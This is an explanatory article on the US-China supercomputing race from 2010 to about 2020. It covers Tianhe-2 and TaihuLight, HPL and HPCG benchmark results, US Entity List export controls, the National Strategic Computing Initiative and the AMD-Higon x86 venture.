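# The US-China supercomputing rivalry and the National Strategic Computing Initiative

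## Tianhe-2 and the US order for a national computing strategy, 2010 to 2015

President Barack Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI) through Executive Order 13702 on 29 July 2015. It was a US federal strategy for high-performance computing (HPC), the use of machines far more powerful than ordinary servers, mainly for simulation and large-scale analysis. The world's top-ranked supercomputer at the time was Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had built around American processors. The United States and China had been competing for first place since 2010. From 2015, the US government also restricted chip sales to the institutions behind the Chinese machines, a practice that helped shape its later controls on chips for artificial intelligence.

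Governments buy supercomputers largely to simulate what they cannot easily test. American weapons scientists use them to judge whether a replacement part in a nuclear warhead will work, without exploding a warhead underground. Government scientists run climate models on them, and Boeing shortened the design process for its 787 airliner by simulating airflow alongside its wind-tunnel tests. These examples come from a 2012 assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, made public in 2023. The White House's *Advancing U.S. Leadership in High-Performance Computing*, by officials Tom Kalil and Jason Miller, says that even in 2015 engineers could model the air around a wing only in simplified form and for a limited range of flight conditions. Intelligence analysts and export officials follow the competition in supercomputing because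 a machine that can model an airliner can also model a missile.

### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500, a voluntary ranking of the 500 fastest systems, is the public measure of that contest. Its editors have updated it twice a year since June 1993 and rank each machine by its best result on a single benchmark, according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), times a computer as it solves a huge dense system of linear equations, one in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The operator chooses the number of equations, n. The prescribed method is a systematic form of the elimination taught in school, and it takes about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations. The machine's score is that count divided by the running time. Ten million equations, for example, need about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take Tianhe-2 about five and a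 half hours.

Scores are in petaflop/s, or 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. An exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s, and an "exascale" machine can reach at least one exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64, or "double precision"), the standard for scientific simulation. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require FP64 throughout. An operator may not compute a rough answer in fewer bits and then refine it, imitate floating-point arithmetic with integers, or use matrix-multiplication methods that reduce the number of operations.

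HPL results always fall short of peak performance, the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Peak performance is calculated by multiplying the number of units by the operations each can finish per clock cycle and by the clock speed. Useful performance, the speed on the programs the machine was bought to run, is usually far lower than either figure.

The reason is mostly memory. Dongarra and Heroux (2013) described the problem in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* in the same month that Tianhe-2 took first place. Jack Dongarra had himself introduced the Linpack benchmark. HPL mostly multiplies dense matrices. The computer reads data in an orderly stream and can fetch the next numbers while it works on the last ones, so the arithmetic units rarely wait. Many scientific simulations do little arithmetic per number and fetch their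 numbers from scattered places in memory. Accelerators, which are extra chips packed with arithmetic units, excel at work like HPL but do much less well on these simulations.

Dongarra and Heroux used an American machine as their example. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, led the November 2012 list with a run in which its graphics chips (GPUs) held all the data and did all the floating-point work. But scientists who moved a real program to Titan would typically start on its ordinary processors and shift only selected parts to the GPUs. Dongarra and Heroux warned that the quickest way to reach an exaflop/s on HPL might be to build a machine very unattractive for real work. They wanted to keep HPL as a stress test and a historical record, but proposed also ranking machines with a second benchmark, HPCG, which solves sparse equations like those that simulations produce.

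### From Tianhe-1A to Tianhe-2

China rose quickly to the top of the TOP500 list. *China*, an article from the US government-backed Institute for Defense Analyses, describes the country as barely visible in high-performance computing in 2002. In November 2010 NUDT's Tianhe-1A, at the national supercomputer centre in Tianjin, took first place with 2.57 petaflop/s, against 1.76 for Oak Ridge's Jaguar, according to TOP500's *November 2010* (2010). It was the first Chinese system to lead the list. Tianhe-1A combined 14,336 Intel Xeon processors with 7,168 NVIDIA GPUs, and its users worked on oil exploration and the simulation of large aircraft, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*. China had 41 systems on that list, the second most of any country, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2010).

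The GPUs gave Tianhe-1A a peak twice Jaguar's, but it achieved only 55% of that peak on HPL, while Jaguar, which had no accelerators, achieved 75% of its own. By November 2012, American machines held the top two places on the TOP500 list and the best Chinese entry had dropped to eighth.

Tianhe-2 then appeared in June 2013, two years ahead of its expected deployment. It ran HPL at 33.86 petaflop/s, nearly double Titan's 17.59, as TOP500's *June 2013* (2013) reports. It also drew 17.8 megawatts, more than double Titan's 8.2. (The ranking's table now lists the machine as "Tianhe-2A", properly the name of a later version.)

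The machine had 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeon processors and three Intel Xeon Phi coprocessors, a type of accelerator. Each Xeon had 12 cores and each Phi had 57, for a total of 195 cores per node and 3.12 million in all. The machine's theoretical peak was 54.90 petaflop/s, and the HPL run reached 61.7% of that.

The chip specifications imply that the Xeon Phi coprocessors supplied 88% of that peak. A Xeon core of this type can finish eight FP64 operations per clock cycle, so a 12-core chip running at 2.2 billion cycles per second peaks at 0.211 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s). The 32,000 Xeons together account for 6.76 petaflop/s, which leaves 48.14 petaflop/s for the 48,000 Xeon Phis, or almost exactly one teraflop/s each.

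So Intel made every chip behind the headline number. NUDT's contribution included the system design and TH Express-2, the network that connected the nodes. This was serious engineering, since 80,000 chips are of little use on one problem if they cannot exchange data quickly. But the fastest computer in the world still depended on a single American supplier.

The benchmark that Dongarra and Heroux proposed gives a partial measure of how well Tianhe-2 performed on real work. The table combines TOP500's figures for June 2013 with the June 2014 results from HPCG (2014), with speeds in petaflop/s.

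| System | Country | Peak | HPL | HPCG | HPL as share of peak | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | China | 54.90 | 33.86 | 0.580 | 61.7% | 1.1% |
| Titan | US | 27.11 | 17.59 | 0.322 | 64.9% | 1.2% |
| K computer | Japan | 11.28 | 10.51 | 0.427 | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| Mira | US | 10.07 | 8.59 | 0.101 | 85.3% | 1.0% |

Tianhe-2 also ranked first on HPCG, which suggests that it was not fast only on HPL, the benchmark that makes headlines. Its lead over Japan's K computer shrank from more than threefold on HPL to about 1.4-fold on HPCG. On HPCG, Titan achieved only a slightly larger share of its peak performance than Tianhe-2, and Mira, an IBM machine without accelerators, achieved a slightly smaller share. Low useful performance was a problem across the field and cannot be attributed to Chinese design.

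### The Entity List

China's dependence on Intel gave Washington leverage, which it could exercise through the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, keeps this list of foreign organisations. Sellers need a licence to send them goods covered by US export rules. Unlike most export controls, which are based on the product, the list is based on the buyer, so Intel may need a licence to sell one Chinese customer a processor that it can sell freely to another.

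BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to name organisations that might divert goods to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). An August 2008 rule widened the grounds for listing to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). Officials must have specific facts, but a significant risk of future involvement in such activities is enough, and they need not show that the organisation broke any American law.

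The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which names are on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets the committee add a name by majority vote but requires a unanimous vote to remove or change an entry, so one reluctant department can keep an organisation on the list for years. An agency that loses a vote can appeal through higher committees as far as the president.

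Under the export rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), each entry specifies which items need a licence and how officials will review applications. Some entries cover every item under US export jurisdiction, and others cover only certain items. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each proposed shipment and may well approve it. Under a presumption of denial, which BIS describes as the most common policy, they will normally refuse, so the effect on a seller is close to a ban.

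A well-known gap is that a listing does not automatically cover a listed organisation's legally separate subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule in September 2025 to extend listings to certain affiliates, then suspended it that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### The Net Assessment of 2012

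NUDT was not on the Entity List when it unveiled Tianhe-2, but American officials were already worried about Chinese supercomputers. In June 2012, a year before Tianhe-2 appeared, an interagency group of intelligence analysts, technical experts, and defence and national security leaders completed a Net Assessment of foreign HPC. The group spent two months on research, with weekly teleconferences, and held a three-day summit with industry representatives in early April 2012, partly in classified session.

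The group judged that the United States led the world by many measures, including the variety of its application programs, its installed machines and its trained workforce, but was "at risk of losing its leading position". Much of its evidence was domestic. A large part of the HPC workforce would retire within a decade, the country was becoming less able to attract and train replacements, and US investment was flat or falling while other countries spent more. The worst outcome the group described was that other countries could deny the United States the top-end components its machines needed, but within three years the United States was denying components to China.

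The assessment classed China as an "aspirant", a country that wanted to lead but was not yet among the leaders. The group quoted Hu Weiwu, designer of China's Godson processors, who had said in 2011 that Chinese chips would need another decade to meet the needs of the home market. It nonetheless thought that aspirants might leapfrog the leaders. NSA-DOE's *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), a report from a meeting convened by the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, reports that the 2012 group thought China's investments made it quite possible for China to overtake the United States. China's rank at the time would not have prompted this view, since Tianhe-1A was fifth on that month's list, which the American machine Sequoia led with 16.3 petaflop/s (TOP500, 2012).

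The group also estimated that the United States knew enough to build exascale-capable machines by 2018, though a usable one would need significant investment and major changes in how computers manage power and memory. It wrongly described exascale as roughly 1,000 times more powerful than any existing machine. An exaflop/s is 1,000 times a petaflop/s, but only about 60 times the speed Sequoia had just achieved.

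### Executive Order 13702

Obama's order, which the Federal Register printed as the White House's *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (2015), sets federal agencies five objectives:

1. Speed up delivery of a "capable exascale" system, with about 100 times the performance of current 10-petaflop systems across a range of government applications.
2. Bring the technology for simulation and the technology for data analysis closer together.
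3. Find, over the next 15 years, a way to keep improving computers after current semiconductor technology reaches its limits.
4. Strengthen the wider national HPC system, including networks, software, access and the workforce.
5. Build lasting collaboration with industry and universities, so that the benefits spread beyond government.

The Department of Energy led the work on exascale simulation, the Department of Defense on data analysis, and the National Science Foundation on scientific discovery and workforce training. Two research agencies took on longer-term research into future computing technology and how to measure it. Five other agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, were to specify early on what they needed from new machines. An Executive Council, under the White House science and budget offices, had 90 days to produce an implementation plan.

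The order set its exascale target at a hundred times the performance of 10-petaflop systems, or one exaflop/s. The target was demanding because it required that performance "across a range of applications". A machine that reached an exaflop/s on HPL but ran weather models slowly would have met the usual definition of exascale without meeting the order's target.

The order gives no delivery date for that machine and provides no money, since only Congress can appropriate funds. On the day Obama signed it, Kalil and Miller wrote that the goal was to be met "over the next decade". The National Strategic Computing Initiative Executive Council's *National Strategic Computing Initiative Strategic Plan* (2016), released that July, gave a firmer target of capable exascale computing by the mid-2020s. The president's budget request for 2017 included $285 million for the Energy Department's part of the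 initiative and $33 million for the National Science Foundation's.

This looks like a slip of six or seven years from the 2012 estimate of 2018, but some of the difference comes from how exascale was defined. The Executive Council still thought someone could build a custom machine with an exaflop of peak performance on specialised benchmarks by the end of the decade. It expected such a machine to be costly to power, very hard to program, short of memory and perhaps unreliable on long calculations, and chose to aim for something better. Dongarra and Heroux had given a very similar warning three years earlier.

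### How far China explains the order

In the order, Obama cited "growing economic dependency on and competition with other nations" but did not mention China. Kalil and Miller did not name China either. When the Executive Council introduced its plan a year later, it wrote of growing international competition.

The best documentary evidence of a Chinese influence is indirect. According to the NSA-DOE report, the NSCI incorporated some of the recommendations of the 2012 assessment. It is hard to establish which ones, because the government released the assessment without its final list of recommendations. The released executive summary calls for educating a new generation of specialists and for long-term partnerships with the companies that supply HPC systems. Both have obvious counterparts in the order's fourth and fifth objectives. But these recommendations have the least to do with China,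 since a country with an ageing workforce and a fragile supplier industry would want them whoever held first place.

Other parts of the order were written for other reasons. Chipmakers were approaching the physical limits of the process that had made computers faster for decades, and the Executive Council wanted research into superconducting, quantum and brain-inspired alternatives over 10 to 20 years. Data analysis had become a second major use of large computers, and genome records and scientific instruments were producing more data than existing systems could comfortably handle. Kalil and Miller also mentioned, in a single clause, artificial intelligence techniques that learn from large numbers of examples. Industry wanted better simulation, most of all in aircraft design. By 2016 the Energy Department had been studying exascale machines for about a decade, so the ambition was older than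 Tianhe-2 and probably older than China's first number-one supercomputer ranking.

Competition with China seems to account for much of the order's urgency but little of its content. From industry roadmaps, the Executive Council concluded that ordinary commercial development would deliver capable exascale machines by 2030, perhaps a few years sooner. The federal programme was meant to bring that forward to the mid-2020s. Nuclear weapons work was one reason to pay for the earlier date. Another was fear of falling behind other countries, and by 2015 American officials had most cause to fear falling behind China.

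The American response aimed squarely at Tianhe-2's builders had already come, from BIS, which put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015.

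## The 2015 chip ban, Sunway TaihuLight and the American alarm, 2015 to 2018

In August 2014, before NUDT was listed, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed an export licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that had helped NUDT build Tianhe-2. Intel applied and the department refused, according to the company's statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*. The refusal became widely known only in April 2015, when Intel confirmed it to reporters.

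The notice covered particular chips for particular projects, so Intel could apparently keep selling the same chips to Inspur for other customers. Inspur did not appear on the Entity List the following February, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*.

### The rule of 18 February 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed four Chinese organisations that day: NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) justified the listings by stating that NUDT had used American processors, coprocessors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that those machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". BIS published no evidence for this belief. US export rules define "nuclear explosive activities" to include research and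 design as well as detonations, so simulating a warhead would qualify.

Sellers needed a licence for every item under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary parts, and could use none of the usual exceptions. The requirement applied whether a listed organisation was the buyer, a middleman or the final user, so a company like Inspur could not get around it by buying chips on NUDT's behalf. BIS skipped the usual public comment period because advance notice would have given the organisations time to stock up or set up aliases.

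On paper, though, BIS chose to review licence applications for the four Chinese organisations case by case rather than ban the exports. Xinhua's *Experts blast US for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015) relays a Wall Street Journal report that such licences were "usually subject to a policy of denial", but that phrase comes from BIS's general description of the Entity List. The same rule reserved the presumption of denial for seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, which it accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. Lawyers quoted in *Blocking of chip exports could backfire* (Welitzkin, 2015) noticed the difference at the time. It may not have mattered much in practice, since the one decision Intel disclosed was a refusal.

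Critics predicted that the measure would backfire. Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and one of the compilers of the TOP500, told Welitzkin that China was already pushing its own chip industry and would now probably speed up. Simon also expected foreign buyers to see American suppliers as less reliable. The Register recalled that Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had argued against tight limits on exports of fast chips because the limits were weakening the American computer industry, on which the agency depended.

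### Tianhe-2 gets a Chinese accelerator

NUDT had planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 by the end of 2015 with Knights Landing, Intel's next Xeon Phi. In July 2015 its system designer, Yutong Lu, told a conference in Germany that the upgrade would instead use a "China Accelerator" and would arrive in 2016, according to The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips*. The chip was derived from digital signal processors, which are common in radar and other military electronics and which NUDT had long designed.

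The upgrade took longer than that, and in September 2017 it was about a quarter complete, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). The accelerator, by then called Matrix-2000, had 128 cores running at 1.2 billion cycles per second. Each core could finish 16 FP64 operations per cycle, which gives 2.46 teraflop/s per chip, compared with about one for the Xeon Phi it replaced. The finished machine, Tianhe-2A, ranked fourth in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018).

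| | Tianhe-2 (2013) | Tianhe-2A (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,000 | 17,792 |
| Accelerators | 48,000 Xeon Phi | 35,584 Matrix-2000 |
| Peak, petaflop/s | 54.90 | 100.68 |
| HPL, petaflop/s | 33.86 | 61.44 |
| HPL as share of peak | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| Power, megawatts | 17.8 | 18.5 |

So NUDT nearly doubled the machine's speed for less than 4% more power. Jack Dongarra, who attended the 2017 presentation, thought it impressive that NUDT had taken only about two years to design a replacement roughly equal to Knights Landing. But Intel's chip could reach 3.46 teraflop/s, about 40% more than the Matrix-2000. The gap in memory bandwidth was wider, since eight channels of the memory NUDT used can deliver at most about 154 gigabytes per second, less than a third of what Knights Landing achieved from its fast on-package memory.

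Every node in the upgraded Tianhe-2A still used two Intel Xeon processors from the original generation. NUDT told Dongarra that a Chinese factory had made the Matrix-2000, but would not disclose the manufacturing process.

The upgrade therefore came about two years late and appeared in the rankings about two and a half years late. Meanwhile, Tianhe-2 kept running on the Intel chips it already had, so the rule did not stop any nuclear weapons work it may have been doing.

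### Sunway TaihuLight

Sunway TaihuLight, at the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, took first place in June 2016, long before Tianhe-2A was ready. It reached 93.0 petaflop/s on HPL, out of a peak of 125.4. It scored 2.75 times as high as Tianhe-2 and drew less power, at 15.4 megawatts. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC), a different organisation from NUDT, built it.

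According to TOP500, TaihuLight has 40,960 nodes, each with one SW26010 processor. It has no separate accelerators. The chip's 260 cores are split into four groups, each with 64 simple computing cores and one fuller core that manages them. Together the cores peak at 3.06 teraflop/s. Chinese engineers designed the chip, and a Chinese factory made it using a 28-nanometre process. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, wrote that this ended any doubt about whether China needed Western technology to compete at the top.

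The chip's designers limited the amount of memory. Instead of the usual data cache, each computing core has 64 kilobytes of fast local storage that the programmer has to manage by hand. The machine has 1.3 petabytes of main memory, slightly less than Japan's K computer, which was about a tenth as fast.

HPCG, the second benchmark that Dongarra and Heroux had proposed, exposes this weakness. *HPCG Update* (Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek, 2016) describes the benchmark as imitating a simulation on a three-dimensional grid. Each equation ties one grid point to its 26 neighbours, so a row of the matrix has at most 27 non-zero numbers, however large the problem is. The computer starts from a guess and improves it in repeated steps. At each step it reads the matrix from memory, does one multiplication and one addition with each number, and combines totals from across the machine.

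A rough calculation shows how hard this is for TaihuLight. An FP64 number takes up eight bytes, so a node that reads 136.5 billion bytes per second can read about 17 billion numbers, enough for 34 billion operations. The node's peak is 3,060 billion operations per second, so even with perfect use of its memory bandwidth it could reach only about 1.1% of that peak on such work.

TaihuLight managed 0.371 petaflop/s on HPCG, or 0.3% of peak, which put it third on that list behind Tianhe-2 (0.580) and the K computer (0.554). On HPL it was 5.3 times as fast as Titan, the best American machine on the HPL list, but on HPCG it was only 15% faster. Anyone judging which country could run the most demanding simulations would have drawn quite different conclusions from the two lists.

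But HPCG is a harsh test, and some real programs did far better. Three of the six finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award for scientific computing, ran on TaihuLight. China had never had a finalist before. A simulation of ocean waves reached 30.7 petaflop/s, and one of how materials separate and coarsen reached 39.7, almost a third of the machine's peak. Both used "explicit" methods, which compute each point's next value directly from its neighbours' current ones. The third, an atmospheric model that won the prize, ran at 1.5 petaflop/s, or 1.2% of peak. It used an "implicit" method, which solves a large system of equations at every time step, much as HPCG does. Implicit methods can take much longer time steps, so they can still produce a forecast quickly at a low rate of arithmetic.

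These results took a lot of work. Dongarra wrote in *International HPC Activities*, slides for an Energy Department advisory committee, that programs moved to TaihuLight unchanged would usually run only on the management cores, and run badly. Ten people worked on one climate model, and their code grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000. Still, 35 applications were running by September 2016, six of them on the full machine.

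### Did the ban produce TaihuLight?

Simon's prediction soon seemed to come true. Sixteen months after BIS listed NUDT, the world's fastest computer had no American processors in it. Dongarra linked the two events in an interview with SC16 (2016), the year's main American supercomputing conference. He said that China had invested heavily in research after the Commerce Department blocked exports and was replacing Intel's chips with its own designs. Many people have since told the story this way.

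China began developing its own supercomputer chips before the 2015 ban. NRCPC had installed an earlier machine, Sunway BlueLight, in 2011, with a 16-core chip that was already the third generation of the ShenWei line. The design of the 260-core chip also predates the ban. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture*, describe a processor with four management cores and 256 computing cores, which they had prototyped on reprogrammable chips. The journal received their paper in November 2013, nine months before the notice to Intel.

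They revised it in October 2014, so the prototype might be a later addition. But *一种面向高性能计算的自主众核处理器结构* ("A homegrown many-core processor architecture for high-performance computing"), a companion paper by Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2015), reports that the design of a prototype chip with the same cores was complete. The journal accepted that paper in November 2014. One of the state grants that funded both papers has a number beginning with 2013.

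Neither paper names the SW26010, and the prototype was a forerunner with a stated peak of just over one teraflop/s, a third of the final chip's. But the layout is the same, and NSA-DOE cited the English paper as a reference on TaihuLight. All this makes it very unlikely that a decision in February 2015 created a machine that was running by the spring of 2016.

Neither NRCPC nor the Wuxi centre was among the four organisations BIS had listed, so the rule did not cut TaihuLight's builders off from Intel. They used ShenWei chips because they had been developing them for years. Feldman concluded that the embargo probably had no effect on TaihuLight's timetable.

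The ban may still have brought the project more money or urgency, and the machine did come online six months early and larger than outsiders had expected. But domestic supercomputing was already a Chinese policy goal, and American analysts had noticed the faster investment in 2012, so it is hard to tell how much the ban added.

Matrix-2000 is much better evidence for Simon's view. NUDT had planned to use an Intel part, lost access to it and replaced it with a Chinese one. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, called the accelerator "plan B". Even here, the ban probably did not start the work. Lu presented most of the eventual design less than five months after the listing, and The Next Platform inferred that NUDT must have been developing the chip for some time. But the ban guaranteed the chip a place in a flagship machine and an order for more than 35,000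 units that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

By delaying Tianhe-2's upgrade, American officials also mainly helped another Chinese machine, TaihuLight, in the TOP500. With Knights Landing, Tianhe-2 would probably have approached 100 petaflop/s well before TaihuLight appeared.

By September 2016 Dongarra was summing up the Chinese attitude as "Anything but from the US", and reported that China's planned exascale system would use no American chips. But China had three teams working towards exascale, and one of them, the server maker Sugon, was building its prototype on x86, the processor architecture used by Intel and AMD.

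### The NSA-DOE meeting

TaihuLight alarmed the American agencies that depend most on supercomputers. On 28 and 29 September 2016 the NSA and the Energy Department gathered about 60 people at a research park of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, to reconsider the 2012 Net Assessment. Forty came from government, ten from industry and ten from universities and other organisations.

They judged that China had gone from an "aspirant" to a "near-peer" of the United States in four years. TaihuLight persuaded them because it was homegrown and ran real research programs, while earlier Chinese machines had impressed them only on benchmarks. They considered a Chinese lead "extremely likely" if nothing changed, and many thought it could come as early as 2020.

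They worried more about supply than about rank. High-performance computing is a small market, and American vendors were tied to expensive designs that had to keep running old software. Chinese teams had little old software and could try cheaper, less conventional designs. If those won the market, the US government might have to pay for its own supply chain. The participants compared this to shipbuilding, where the US Navy supports dedicated suppliers because the commercial yards have moved abroad. Some participants from industry cautioned against reading China's motives as mainly military, saying that the Chinese researchers they knew talked about reducing poverty and making better products. But NSA-DOE noted that programs for designing reactors and jet engines are also a good guide to a country's ability to design weapons.

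The participants asked for about ten years of federal spending well above historical levels, but did not specify an amount. They chose that length because industry representatives expected China's cost advantage in research to nearly vanish within five to ten years, after which American inventiveness could count for more. Their most common request was for research into new computer architectures, including chips specialised for particular kinds of work.

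They also complained, under the heading of partnerships with industry, that export controls on supercomputer components hurt American companies abroad and "do little to retard the development of foreign competition". Several participants said that decisions from the 1980s still soured working relationships. They wanted the NSCI's leaders to modernise the export control process to reflect what China could now build and how it did business. They also wanted the leaders to explore exempting federally supported supercomputing innovations from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the separate and stricter rules for military technology.

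This position is striking because the NSA and the Energy Department convened the meeting nineteen months after BIS had listed NUDT, and the Energy Department has a seat on the committee that made the listing. But the evidence was thin, because the participants offered anecdotes and did not discuss the 2015 rule, and some were vendors with an interest in selling more freely. They did not define "modernising" in detail, and recommended a further meeting of people who knew trade law.

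### The exascale date moves to 2021

In June 2016 Dongarra told SC16 that China was aiming for exascale in 2020 and the United States in 2023. The Energy Department later moved up the date for its first exascale machine to 2021. Competition with China is the obvious explanation, and the department knew about the Chinese plans because Dongarra had presented them to its advisers.

However, neither Dongarra's slides nor the NSA-DOE report gives China as a reason for an earlier date. The participants in the September meeting considered the exascale programme a part of the NSCI that was clearly under way, and their rough timeline allowed until 2025 for a capable system. They wanted extra effort mostly outside the exascale programme. The documents therefore show that the department was worried about China, but not that this worry led it to bring the date forward.

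Another pressure was domestic. Intel and Cray had originally agreed to deliver Aurora, the machine assigned to 2021, to Argonne National Laboratory in 2018 with a peak of 180 petaflop/s. The change brought the exascale programme forward by two years but delayed Argonne's computer by three.

### Doubts about the alarm

Feldman (2017) disputed the agencies' diagnosis that March in *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC*, replying that the situation was probably not so dire, "at least not yet". TaihuLight's shortage of memory would limit it on many programs. To take the market from American companies, China would have to match them in networks, storage and much else besides processors, and Feldman thought it far-fetched that it could make all of this obsolete in ten years. He also suggested that Americans might be exaggerating Chinese achievements to win funding. That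 suspicion has some force, since many participants in the meeting worked for laboratories, agencies or vendors that stood to gain from a surge. Their interest does not make them wrong about TaihuLight, whose prize-winning software anyone could examine.

Feldman forecast that three new Energy Department machines would outperform TaihuLight within 9 to 18 months. Summit, at Oak Ridge, did so fifteen months later, taking first place in June 2018 with 122.3 petaflop/s on HPL. It was the first American machine to lead the list since Titan in November 2012. Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore, came third with 71.6 petaflop/s, behind TaihuLight's unchanged 93.0. Aurora, the third machine, was still years away.

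## Wider blacklists, undisclosed Chinese machines and US exascale, 2018 to 2024

In 2018, the year Summit took first place, Chinese state media reported that all three of China's exascale teams had finished prototypes, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. Two of the prototypes were successors to the Sunway and Tianhe machines, and the third was Sugon's. BIS took action against the teams a year later.

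### The rule of 24 June 2019

In the Federal Register (2019), BIS identified Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's development of exascale computing. NUDT was already on the Entity List, so BIS added the other two. It cited Sugon's public acknowledgement that its machines had various military customers and uses. It also said that the Jiangnan Institute belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff and that its mission was to support military modernisation. BIS did not mention Sunway, but NUDT and Sugon were behind two of the three prototypes, so the Jiangnan Institute was evidently behind the Sunway one.

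BIS also listed three companies in Sugon's chip business. Sugon was the majority owner of Higon, which held stakes in two Chengdu firms. One, Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, designs server processors and is known as Hygon, a name easily confused with Higon. The other, Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, or HMC, also works on integrated circuits. BIS judged that Sugon's ownership created a significant risk of future involvement, though it did not accuse any of the three of past misconduct. It had to name each company because a listing does not automatically cover subsidiaries.

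All five newcomers needed a licence for every item under US export jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial.

BIS also found that NUDT had kept buying since 2015 under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. The alias was easy to recognise for anyone who knew the university's Chinese name, which includes "Guofang Keji" ("defence technology"), and that Hunan is its home province. But a seller who checked customers only against the English name could have missed it. BIS did not disclose what NUDT had bought.

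BIS tightened NUDT's terms on the same day. In 2015 it had promised to review licence applications case by case, but the revised entry has a presumption of denial. That entry cites only the 2015 and 2019 rules, so the change must have come with the 2019 rule. BIS's explanation of the revision mentions the alias and the addresses but not the stricter policy. A March 2021 copy of the Entity List, in the University of Georgia's *Export Control*, still has the Guangzhou centre, home of Tianhe-2, under case-by-case review. So for almost two years at least, NUDT, which built Tianhe-2, faced stricter terms than the centre that operated it.

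In 2015, BIS objected to NUDT's use of American chips in machines that it believed served nuclear weapons work. In 2019, it instead targeted organisations that were designing Chinese machines and Chinese-branded chips, and it accused none of the five of nuclear work. When it restated its old case against NUDT, it added "military simulation" to the nuclear charge. The three main targets were all leaders in exascale computing, but that was not a legal ground by itself, since BIS still relied on military customers, army ownership and corporate links.

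Sugon also bought American chips. The listing therefore affected Intel and Nvidia too, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. The listing came a week before President Donald Trump was due to discuss trade with President Xi Jinping, so it may have been intended partly to gain bargaining power.

### AMD's venture with Higon

The Higon companies existed because of an American firm, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). AMD and Intel are the two main makers of x86 processors, which run most of the world's server software, and their patents keep nearly everyone else out of the market. In the mid-2010s AMD was short of cash, and China wanted a fast x86 chip it could call its own.

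AMD and Higon formed their joint venture in February 2016. AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2019 describes it as two legal entities, with AMD holding a majority of one and a minority of the other. AMD contributed patents instead of money and had no duty to cover losses. It licensed technology to the venture for $293 million, payable as the work reached milestones, and expected a royalty on the chips sold.

*Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020) reports that AMD owned 51% of HMC and 30% of Hygon, and that Higon owned the rest of both. It also describes AMD as Higon's majority owner, but AMD calls Higon a third party in its filing, and BIS names Sugon as Higon's majority owner. HMC, which AMD controlled, held the x86 technology. PC Gamer's *China starts building x86 processors based on AMD's Zen architecture* links this structure to AMD's cross-licensing agreement with Intel, which limited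 what AMD could pass on.

A chip then went through these steps:

1. AMD licensed HMC one processor core design, from its first "Zen" generation, with a suggested layout for the whole chip.
2. HMC showed Hygon the floorplan but not the underlying design code.
3. Hygon asked for changes, and AMD engineers at HMC approved or rejected them.
4. Hygon ordered chips from HMC, which had them made by GlobalFoundries, a contract manufacturer based in the United States.
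5. HMC sold the finished silicon to Hygon, which packaged it and sold it in China as the Dhyana processor.

Some of the changes were ordinary localisation, such as support for Chinese encryption methods. Others made the chip slower. In the tests reported in AnandTech's *Hygon CPUs*, the Dhyana handled integers about as well as AMD's own server chip but completed additions and subtractions in some vector instructions at half the rate. Floating-point division and square roots were also slower. The testers suspected that AMD had to slow these instructions to export the design. Supercomputers rely most on floating-point arithmetic, so it would have been a sensible capability to restrict.

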